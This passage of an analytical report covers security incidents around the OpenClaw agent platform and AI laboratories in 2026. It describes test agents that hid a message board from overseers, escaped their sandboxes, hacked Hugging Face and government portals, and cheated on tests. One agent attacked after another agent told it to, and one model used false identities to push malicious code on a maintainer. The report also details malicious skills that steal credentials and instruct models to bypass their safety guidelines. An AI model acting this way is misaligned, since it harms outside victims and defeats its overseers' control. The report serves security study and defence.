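ClawHub was much worse. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills among the first 2,857, or 12 percent. All but six appeared to come from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. By February 16 the company had found 824 among more than 10,700 skills, a smaller share because the marketplace had grown faster than the number of malicious skills. Bitdefender, another security company, put the share at about 17 percent in the first few weeks, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

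*ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found far fewer malicious skills than Koi did. It classed 49 of 2,556 skills, under 2 percent, as likely malicious. The counts may differ because the audits looked at ClawHub before and after a wave of uploads. Koi could also count hundreds of nearly identical skills once it had recognized the first few. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection for testing scanners, includes 703 confirmed malicious skills from ClawHub, all from only 50 accounts. Banning those accounts would remove all 703, though a banned publisher can often open another account.

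Security vendors have also published counts of vulnerable skills, which readers can easily mistake for counts of malicious ones. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that Snyk found 283 skills with critical flaws that expose credentials. The figure in eSecurity Planet's *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities* comes from ClawSecure, a company that audits skills.

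| Who counted | Skills examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first study | 31,132 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Vulnerable, for any reason | 26.1% |
| Snyk, according to TechInformed | 3,984 on ClawHub | Vulnerable, with credentials exposed | 283 (7.1%) |
| ClawSecure, according to eSecurity Planet | More than 2,890 popular OpenClaw skills | Vulnerable | Over 41% |
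| Liu and colleagues, second study | 98,380 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Malicious, confirmed by running them | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, February 16 | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 OpenClaw skills | Likely malicious | 49 (1.9%) |
| Wang and colleagues, *MalSkills* | 150,108 from seven marketplaces | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 400 (0.27%) |

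### The password stealers

The ClawHavoc skills imitated tools people were likely to want. Koi counted 111 that posed as cryptocurrency tools and 57 that offered to summarize or download YouTube videos. Another 29 had names close to ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped it. The campaign later added fake security scanners.

According to the listing, the skill needed another component installed first, and that component was the malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, Telegram conversations, documents, server login keys, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. On Windows it was a program that recorded keystrokes.

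Koi mostly describes people following these installation instructions themselves, while Unit 42 describes agents doing it for them. Either way, the stealer ran as an ordinary program with no model involved. A model provider could have helped only if an agent was doing the installing and the provider's model refused to follow the instructions.

The six other malicious skills in Koi's first audit were more varied. Two seemed to do their advertised job but contained a back door that gave the attacker control of the whole machine. Another posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's file of keys to a stranger. The remaining three used a fake login tool to deliver malware.

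Popularity was not a reliable sign that a skill was safe. Chang and colleagues at Cisco tested OpenClaw with a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which someone had pushed to first place in the marketplace's rankings. OpenClaw ran the skill, which silently sent data to a server the skill's author controlled and instructed the model to bypass the model's safety guidelines. The researchers called the skill functionally malware.

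### Screening, and what got through

In February OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, would check every skill on ClawHub. Besides looking for known malware, the service analyzes what a skill's code does. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills every day, because an author can turn a clean skill into a malicious one. The maintainers warned that the scanning was "not a silver bullet" and could miss cleverly hidden prompt injections. ClawHub later added its own scanner, ClawScan.

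In March, the *MalSkills* study by Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 malicious skills on ClawHub, despite both checks, and another 32 across two other marketplaces that advertise security checks. The researchers reported all of them, but the marketplaces had not yet confirmed them when the study came out.

Unit 42 watched ClawHub from February to May and described five malicious skills that the screening did not block. Two of them, published on May 17 for users of the financial charting site TradingView, led to a password stealer for Macs. They used the same kind of fake requirement as ClawHavoc, more than three months after Koi exposed it. One had passed ClawHub's audit, and the other had no verdict.

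The scanners missed a third skill because they did not fully examine one of its files. The security company JFrog had publicly identified the skill as malicious in March, but people could still download it from ClawHub in mid-May. This delay is worrying because removing the skill required no new detection method. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On June 1, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help with screening.

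Five skills in four months is not many, but Unit 42 did not report how many skills it had checked or how many the screening had stopped, so the failure rate is unknown.

### Criminal use of running agents

The last two of the five skills Unit 42 reported used the agents themselves to make money, and they are the best evidence of criminals exploiting working OpenClaw installations. One, called letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into its organizer's wallet to join the launch of a new joke currency. The organizer bought in at the lowest price before the agents received anything. Outside buyers could then mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, and the organizer could sell to them at a profit. Unit 42 called this a pump-and-dump scheme.

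The other, money-radar, posed as a financial adviser for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It made the agent recommend brokers, banks and exchanges through links that earned the publisher a commission. The agent downloaded the list of about 60 products from the publisher's website each time it used the skill, so the publisher could change the advice after installation. Moltbook's checklist and the "constitution" that a researcher gave Ash had the same weakness.

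Unit 42 did not report how many agents took part in either scheme or how much anyone lost. There is also no count of the password stealers' victims. Koi analyzed working malware and found live servers behind it. This is strong evidence that someone tried to steal passwords, but it does not show how often they succeeded.

The much larger numbers in the press are estimates of how many agents exist. eSecurity Planet mentions more than 2.2 million deployed agents, while VentureBeat's *OpenClaw 500000 instances no enterprise kill switch* gives a figure of 500,000. A security executive told VentureBeat that companies already had unmanaged "ghost agents" on their networks. That is plausible, but agents can be unmanaged without having been hijacked.

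### Claw Chain and other faults in the code

Attackers could also look for flaws in OpenClaw itself. The data-security company Cyera joked in *The OpenClaw Security Saga* that finding a critical flaw in OpenClaw had become almost "a rite of passage" for researchers. Cyera then found four flaws, together called Claw Chain, which OpenClaw's developers fixed in April 2026.

Pirch and colleagues counted more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw in about the first six months after its release. Five were critical and 41 were high severity. The total is high partly because many people were looking for vulnerabilities.

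### What researchers measured

The clearest published success rates for hijacking by prompt injection still come from the 2026 public contest, where attacks in material the agent was reading had single-digit success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hijacking an agent through a malicious skill is easier to begin, because the operator has chosen to install the skill and the agent is supposed to follow its instructions. The second study by Liu and colleagues cites earlier work in which a skill's instruction file alone was enough to get past Claude Code's safeguards.

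The *MalSkills* study has the most useful numbers on defenses. Its scanner maps what a skill's files do together, then uses a language model to judge the purpose. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, with five models doing the judging.

| Model used in the scanner | Malicious skills caught (of 100) | Harmless skills wrongly flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 92 | 5 |
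| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 14 |

Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the ranking matters less than the trade-off. Gemini caught the most malicious skills but wrongly flagged almost a quarter of the harmless ones. When the researchers replaced the model's judgment with fixed rules, false alarms rose from 5 to 49 in 100. Harmless skills often do things that look dangerous, such as downloading and running an installer, and fixed rules can't identify the purpose of those actions.

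False alarms are an especially big problem when malicious skills are rare. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the larger scan of 150,108 skills would have flagged about 7,500 harmless ones. The scanner flagged 620 skills, of which 220 were not malicious. Typical harmless skills must therefore have been easier to recognize than those in the test. But people still had to read all 620, and a marketplace that automatically blocked every flagged skill would have removed 220 that it should have kept. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the scan missed.

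Pirch and colleagues studied a different defense, limiting what an agent can do after something has fooled it. Besides OpenClaw, they examined IronClaw, which is designed primarily for security; Nanobot, which has a small codebase; and NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a protected environment. Only NemoClaw sandboxed the whole agent and filtered all its network connections, but even there a malicious skill could replace a trusted tool with a tampered one. IronClaw confined some tools and limited which websites they could contact, while OpenClaw had no network filter and only partial sandboxing.

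Security-focused agents tend to have fewer features. Pirch and colleagues also found that running any of the four safely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. Asking for permission more often can backfire, because people tire of the prompts and approve everything.

### Platform design, weak models or careless users

Researchers disagree about what to fix first. Pirch and colleagues blame the platforms' design and want platforms to treat the model as completely untrusted, the way an operating system treats a user who might click on anything. The platform would block a weather skill from accessing email even if the model had been hijacked. They don't expect a reliable fix for prompt injection in the foreseeable future.

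Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) reach a similar view in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* based on complaints about OpenClaw. They analyzed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues and identified 521 instances of known types of software weakness, mostly in access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. They saw these as recurring failures to separate trusted from untrusted parts of the system, and thought fixing bugs one at a time would not be enough. The reports came from users and developers, and the researchers did not check whether each weakness was exploitable.

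*Security of OpenClaw Agents* gives more weight to the model. Wang and colleagues point out that once a model has accepted a false goal, that goal shapes its later plans and choice of tools, so one successful injection can redirect a whole task. A platform's permissions might not help if the redirected task needed only access that the agent already had, such as the ability to send email.

Others blame the people who set the agents up. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* argues that bad configuration is often at least as great a risk as faults in the code, since an agent with too many permissions and its safeguards turned off can be dangerous without any bug. Cyera was worried about employees who try OpenClaw in their spare time and then connect it to their employer's systems. Security seems to have interested only a minority of users. Of the more than 25,000 Reddit posts from OpenClaw communities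 that Akhond and colleagues started with, fewer than one in 150 described a concrete security concern.

Platform design seems the most important of the three. Better models would help against prompt injection, but the largest campaign on ClawHub mainly relied on getting a person or an agent to install ordinary malware. A sandbox would have contained much of the damage when an agent installed it. It would not have protected people who followed a skill's instructions and installed the malware on their own computers, so the marketplace also needed to catch these skills before anyone saw them.

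Users had little reliable information to go on, though they could have been more careful. The top-ranked skill was malicious, and so was at least one that had passed the marketplace's audit. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) found similar weaknesses in two professionally developed, formally reviewed commercial products and concluded that user approval was not a reliable safeguard.

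### Money, passwords and loss of control

Most of the attackers wanted things they could sell or spend. Of the 400 malicious skills that the *MalSkills* study confirmed, 359 were designed to steal data. Most of the 82 hidden malicious skills in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) were also credential stealers or malicious installers. Smaller groups in that study targeted the agent itself. Some turned off its safety controls or copied every message from its user, and others connected it to a server from which the attacker could send it commands.

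Even those cases are criminal misuse and fall far short of loss of control, because the attackers wanted agents that obeyed them. None of the attacks in these studies aimed to make an agent copy itself to new machines or pay its own running costs.

Two of the criminals' techniques could still be useful to someone with that goal. According to Unit 42, some of the early skills that posed as updaters also created a scheduled job that kept the attacker's connection open after the user removed the skill. The letssendit scheme got agents with different operators to pool real money on instructions from a single publisher. These were basic versions of the persistence and funding that rogue replication would need, although in both cases a person gave the orders and collected the money.

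## Laboratories lose control of their own test agents, summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. They were the first group of AI agents known to have attacked another company with nobody directing them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related failure in the same month, and by early October OpenAI had disclosed several more. Both organizations had security teams and monitoring that few people running OpenClaw at home can match.

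### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. The company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but the released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

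Agents had been getting around both restrictions since May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they began leaving notes for each other on an internal server, which gradually became a message board. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff back to the message board, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the agents' heavy traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7, before the people in charge of its response understood what the message board meant.

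On July 8 the agents reached the public internet while looking for answers to the test. Part of the test may have been impossible, since 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among those 198. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Between July 11 and 13 they ran their own code on 41 of its servers, obtained internal keys and downloaded four private collections of code.

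Most of the agents had already found an answer by cheating, but they wrongly expected the grading program to reject it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not raise their scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and removed the intruder. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions with hosted models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. OpenAI had turned off its own safety filters for the attacker.

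OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on its research systems. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face keys among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the keys after the break-in. OpenAI publicly disclosed its responsibility on July 21. The alert that exposed the agents came 11 days after they first gained internet access. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible.

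Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used the unapproved channel between July 7 and 13. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports that about 700 took part in the hacking. Both figures could be right, since an agent could read the message board without joining the attack.

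Some agents refused. One called what others were doing "clearly unethical" and left. Another recognized that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted a message telling it to. The agent that posted the message had no more authority than the strangers who gave orders to Ash in the February experiment.

### What other people's keys made possible

The agents used keys that users of Hugging Face and other services had left public, and an outside application that required no login.

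The people who left those keys public had nothing to do with OpenAI's test. Their carelessly secured infrastructure gave working accounts to a capable agent that nobody had intended to release. OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. The agents used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two.

A laboratory's ability to contain its agents therefore depends partly on how well outsiders secure their own accounts and computers. OpenAI can strengthen its test environment, but it cannot make other people cancel their leaked keys, many of which keep working for years. An exposed copy of OpenClaw could be even more useful to an escaped agent than a leaked key, because it can provide a computer and a paid connection to a model as well as an account.

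Protecting the keys better might not have prevented the attack, because the agents also found previously unknown software flaws at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which the owners of the keys could not have fixed. The owner of the open application may have been a professional too, since the application ran a test of hacking ability similar to OpenAI's.

OpenAI's September disclosures also involved keys. Its agents had used developer keys they found online to get US Census Bureau data, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the keys were used in an incident involving the Department of Education, and that the agents gathered only public information. In another case, an internal model published a researcher's GitHub key while trying to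 cheat on a mathematics task.

### Whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI says its customer safeguards would have detected the attack. Its filters would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. A second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and standing instructions from Codex, its coding agent, the tendency to compromise outside systems fell by more than 99 percent.

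OpenAI also has monitors that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It calculated that the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This conclusion is believable, but OpenAI reached it after the incident and after using what it learned to improve the monitors. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff received an alert on June 27, traced it to the test and let the test continue.

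The claim applies much less to agents outside OpenAI's service. A self-hosted agent that calls an OpenAI model still has to get past the company's filters, but OpenClaw supplies its own instructions and surrounding software, so the improvement measured with Codex may not carry over. An open-weight model running on a private computer has none of these protections unless its operator adds them. OpenAI's results are therefore good evidence that safeguards around a dangerous model can work, but they are no evidence that the model would be safe without them. The company expected other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

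### The Mythos 5 test

AISI had given its agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, so the incident was not an escape. The institute had also switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

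That leaves nine of the 43 runs Mythos 5 took part in, or about one in five. The rate is specific to this test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task, but in others it misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Scott Shambaugh was in a similar position in February, when MJ Rathbun attacked him in an insulting article for rejecting its code, but MJ Rathbun was not trying to harm the project's users. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the agents from succeeding.

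The activity began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on July 28. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The institute had no dedicated monitoring of the test as it ran. Such monitoring could have caught the behavior sooner, and the institute is now adding it. It also now requires a specific justification before giving test agents internet access.

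AISI published its account on August 4. OpenAI disclosed two further incidents the same day, including one in which a model broke into a real website (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

### A German wiki and Australian government websites

OpenAI's agents had also used a little-visited German programming site, DseWiki, as a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tests. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits in May and June, and that researchers discovered the edits only in late August.

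OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story on September 4. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It considered the incident similar to ones it had already disclosed and pointed out that the industry had no standard for reporting such behavior.

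The delay in the Australian case was longer. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed a government portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, while looking up answers for an internal test. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified officials on September 10. The notice went to a general email address, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The agents obtained summary health statistics and internal file names. They did not reach individual medical records, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

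Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and how the company had told the government. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologized for the unauthorized access and the company's handling of it. Days later, on October 2, OpenAI revealed that a model had also taken unpublished fire statistics from a New South Wales government service, probably in June.

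### The September pause

On September 20, a research model in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The incident was much less serious than the July attack, but it happened after two months of work on containment. OpenAI's safety argument had depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

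The monitoring worked this time. An alert appeared within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until a person stopped it.

On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had extended the halt to cover training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. According to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause ended on October 1. ChatGPT and the company's service for outside developers kept running throughout. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one with more work on the model's behavior. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August because of the Hugging Face attack.

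### Laboratory and amateur incidents compared

The laboratory incidents show an uneven record on noticing problems and reporting them.

| Incident | When it began | When the organization noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 8, with internet access | July 19 | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
| Mythos 5 test | July 25 | July 28 | August 4 |
| German wiki | May | Not public | September 4, from Reuters |
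| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | Late September, from the government |
| OpenAI training run | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | September 25 |

The laboratories' agents were far more capable than the amateur ones. In February, OpenClaw agents had deleted email, obeyed strangers and published an insulting article. OpenAI's agents found new flaws and broke into a professionally defended company. OpenAI also let some of them reason for much longer than its customers can, using computing time that a hobbyist would have to pay for. The agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to join the message board.

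But most of the failures around the model resembled those in the amateur cases. Nobody was watching closely enough, the barriers had holes, and staff who saw a warning let the agents continue. The main difference was that OpenAI had a stronger model. As stronger models become available to everyone, the same loss of control will be possible on amateur platforms.

The laboratories did surprisingly badly at detection. OpenAI took about two months to discover the Australian breach, whereas Summer Yue noticed her agent's mistake while it was happening. The comparison is a little unfair, because she was watching her own inbox, and similar agents may have done harm that nobody noticed. Laboratories can at least search their records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had reached real outside systems, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report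 in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. Two of the affected companies had not known until Anthropic told them.

Nobody can carry out a similar review of tens of thousands of separate OpenClaw installations, so the record of amateur incidents is almost certainly less complete. The larger number of serious laboratory incidents therefore does not prove that laboratories are the greater danger.

The speed of disclosure also depended heavily on who was involved. AISI published its report a week after finding the problem. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident one day after linking its agents to it, but took months in other cases. No US law required it to report any of these incidents. The EU's AI Act gives providers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would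 not say when.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on July 23, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that its reporting duty excludes events during structured testing, so the bill would not have closed the gap. Still, the victims of these incidents eventually had a company to hold responsible, whereas Shambaugh never learned who ran the agent that attacked him.

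The clearest difference was that OpenAI could shut the agents down, because it owned the model and the computers. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs within hours of the July 19 alert. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models and locked their files, though on July 29 it found and stopped one more version that was still running. The agents had left material in other people's accounts, but they could not keep working without the model.

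For that reason, the Hugging Face attack was not loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it. For several days the agents acted outside anyone's control, with access to resources, a harmful direction and no effective supervision. But OpenAI could regain control without extreme cost once it understood what was happening. OpenAI still called the attack a "warning shot". If equally capable agents had been running on an open-weight model, no company could have locked the files, and stopping the agents would have required finding every machine they were using.

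## Audits, safer defaults and new rules, autumn 2026

No company can switch off every copy of OpenClaw the way OpenAI switched off its test agents, so the platform's safety depends on how the project writes the software and how people run it. Development became much more professional during 2026, as OpenClaw gained paid engineers, corporate partners and an outside security audit, but anyone could still run the software however they liked.

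### From hobby project to foundation

In mid-February, Peter Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation. *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as wanting to build "an agent that even my mum can use", which he believed would need a lot more thought about safety. He had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the project's server, according to Fortune, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also approached him. MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* reports that OpenAI was already sponsoring the project.

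The OpenClaw Foundation, a US nonprofit, had ten named staff, six of them engineers, when OpenClaw introduced it in the summer. Tencent had added full-time maintainers to work on security, and Red Hat, a business software company, had contributed a team that included a core maintainer. The University of Michigan was the largest donor, and OpenAI was another major donor.

The foundation has close ties to OpenAI, although it describes itself as neutral ground for every AI laboratory. Steinberger works at OpenAI, leads a team there called Claw Labs, and still makes OpenClaw's main technical decisions. OpenAI also gives the project use of its models and of Codex Security, a tool that searches code for flaws. This support is probably good for safety, since a hobby project could not have paid for it. These ties give OpenAI influence over the code but no control over anyone's installation, because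 the license lets people copy and change the software freely.

The foundation also claims that people create 4.5 million new agents every week. That would be 234 million a year, so the figure probably counts repeated installations or downloads, not people.

### What version 2.0 changed

OpenClaw 2.0 came out on August 30. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, explains that the developers set out to simplify installation and ended up changing every part of the software. Setup now starts from what is already on the computer, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key or a local model. The operator then finishes configuring it by talking to the agent. The developers also moved conversation records into a database, and Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, advises users to back up before upgrading.

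Easier setup gives beginners fewer security settings to get wrong, but it also lets them run an agent with real keys before they learn what it can access.

Another new feature, shared cloud sessions, lets several people work with the same agent or hand a task to each other without losing its history. Rudolph suggests families and teams might use it.

The release contained more than 16,000 code changes, about half of all those the project had ever accepted. They came from 933 people, 569 of them first-time contributors. If most of the changes arrived in the nearly seven weeks since the previous release, the project was accepting more than 300 a day. A small staff and its volunteers could not have read all of them closely, so they must have relied on automated tests for much of the checking. An audit of code that changes this fast also goes out of date quickly.

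### The Trail of Bits audit

Trail of Bits, a security company, audited OpenClaw through an OpenAI program called Patch the Planet. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*, reported the program's launch in June. The results are in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of OpenClaw's own account. The auditors searched the code with help from OpenAI's Codex, and people at Trail of Bits reviewed its findings. They confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none of them critical. Two were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low.

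One of several recurring causes was that a long task could keep running after the permission behind it was revoked. Suppose the landlord lets her brother use her agent, and he tells it to write to every tenant she has had in ten years, which will take three hours. Ten minutes in, they quarrel and she removes his access. If the software checked his permission only at the start, the agent would go on sending letters for almost three hours. The remedy is to check again during the task, so that removing someone's access takes effect immediately.

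Restrictions also failed to carry over when an agent split a request into several steps, so a limit on what the brother may do could apply to his request but not to the work that followed from it. OpenClaw also had more than one internal name for some things, so a rule attached to one name could miss the others. Sometimes it checked one resource and then acted on a different one.

OpenClaw's developers fixed "all actionable issues" in version 2.0 and in 2026.7.33, a long-term support release. ClawBeat does not explain what made an issue actionable, so the developers may have chosen not to fix some findings.

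The audit found no critical flaws, which is encouraging for software that had let strangers take over whole machines in January. But OpenAI's program supported the audit, OpenAI employs the project's founder, and the public account comes from the project itself. It is also unclear whether Trail of Bits counted successful prompt injections, because OpenClaw's maintainers do not treat a prompt injection alone as a vulnerability.

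Revoking access is one way to stop an agent, so this kind of flaw affects whether people can keep control. A related limit remains by design. According to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, a command running in the background keeps the secrets it started with until it ends or someone stops it. An operator who deletes a key from OpenClaw therefore has to stop those commands too. Cancelling the key at the service that issued it is safer, because every copy then stops working.

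### Unencrypted secrets and an optional sandbox

In August, The Register reported two criticisms of OpenClaw that concerned deliberate choices rather than bugs. OpenClaw stored secrets on disk without encryption and left the sandbox for untrusted code off by default.

The project's documentation confirms that the encryption is missing. OpenClaw relies on file permissions, which keep out other user accounts on the same machine. They don't stop a program that runs under the operator's own account, as the password stealers on ClawHub did. OpenClaw also recommends encrypting the whole disk, which protects a stolen laptop but not one that is switched on and unlocked. Operators who want stronger protection can connect an outside password vault.

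NemoClaw, which was built by professional developers, also keeps its credentials in a plain file protected by file permissions, according to NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026).

OpenClaw now has a better way to protect keys, a proxy that hides them from the agent. The agent's command receives a placeholder instead of the key. When the command contacts a website that the operator has approved for that key, the proxy swaps in the real key just before the request leaves the machine. A hijacked agent that tried to send the key to a stranger would send only the placeholder, though it could still misuse the key on the approved site. The proxy is off by default. It also does not work for commands inside the sandbox, so an operator cannot use both to protect the same command.

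The sandbox is fairly strict once someone turns it on. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes a container with no internet connection and, by default, no view of the agent's normal working folder. This helps explain why the sandbox is optional, since many useful commands need the internet. A person who installed OpenClaw in the usual way also has to build the container by hand before the sandbox will run. The gateway stays outside the sandbox, which the developers call "not a perfect security boundary".

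Steinberger had already answered this kind of criticism in a post on OpenClaw's blog, written some time after the end of April. He argued that nothing that runs tools and holds credentials is safe by default, and that OpenClaw is for "one trusted person per agent". He warned that anyone who shares an agent with people they don't trust also shares its access, and he advised companies to give each group separate agents and keys and to turn on the sandbox.

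He also thought many critics were chasing credit. Between January 10 and April 30, the project received 1,309 security reports and closed 746 of them as invalid. Of 109 reports labeled critical, the maintainers published only 14. Some people had reported the agent's ability to run commands, which is its intended function. The maintainers were judging reports by their own rules, but the baseless ones were clearly a burden. Even so, they published 535 reports, almost five a day.

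His complaint about the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, in which twenty researchers tried to mislead six agents, is only partly convincing. He objected that the researchers had disabled guardrails, given the agents broad command access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as normal. His objection is fair on access by strangers, since unknown people cannot talk to the agent through most channels on an ordinary installation. But an ordinary installation also has no sandbox and runs commands without asking.

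Version 2.0 has since weakened the "one trusted person" defense, because a family or team can share an agent. Its members may trust each other completely, but people leave teams and couples separate. The software then has to tell its users apart and withdraw access reliably, and the audit found some of its faults in these functions.

### Old versions, copies and rivals

These repairs help only the operators who install them. It is unknown how many of the control panels that Censys found exposed in October ran a repaired version. The long-term support release should help cautious operators who want the fixes without rebuilding their setup. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) links to a guide to automatic updates, but operators who have forgotten about an agent on a rented server will use neither the guide nor the support release.

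Fixes take even longer to reach users of products that copy OpenClaw's code. The Chinese security company 360 confirmed 23 vulnerabilities across OpenClaw and ten products derived from it, according to its *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis*, which also examined how weaknesses pass into products that reuse the code. When OpenClaw fixes a fault, the maker of each derived product has to notice the fix, adapt it and release a new version, which users then have to install. The fault remains in products whose makers have lost interest in maintaining them.

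The Trail of Bits audit did not cover the rival platforms Hermes Agent, from the AI startup Nous Research, or NanoClaw, by the programmer Gavriel Cohen. NanoClaw is much smaller than OpenClaw and runs its agents in containers by default, which makes it a safer starting point. The developers of both programs can read about OpenClaw's mistakes and look for similar ones, but nobody can make them. Operators also move between platforms, and OpenClaw publishes instructions for switching from Hermes. Anyone who switches should cancel the keys left in the old installation.

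The best protections may go mainly to businesses. Microsoft has announced Scout, a set of always-on agents that use OpenClaw's technology with added security controls and their own identities. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) reports that OpenClaw was courting large companies by November. Hobbyists who download the free version get the repaired code but have no security department to configure it for them.

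### What governments require

Government measures on agent platforms mostly apply to companies and state bodies. Someone running an agent at home is hardly covered at all.

| Measure | Date | Legal force | Does it cover a lone hobbyist? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
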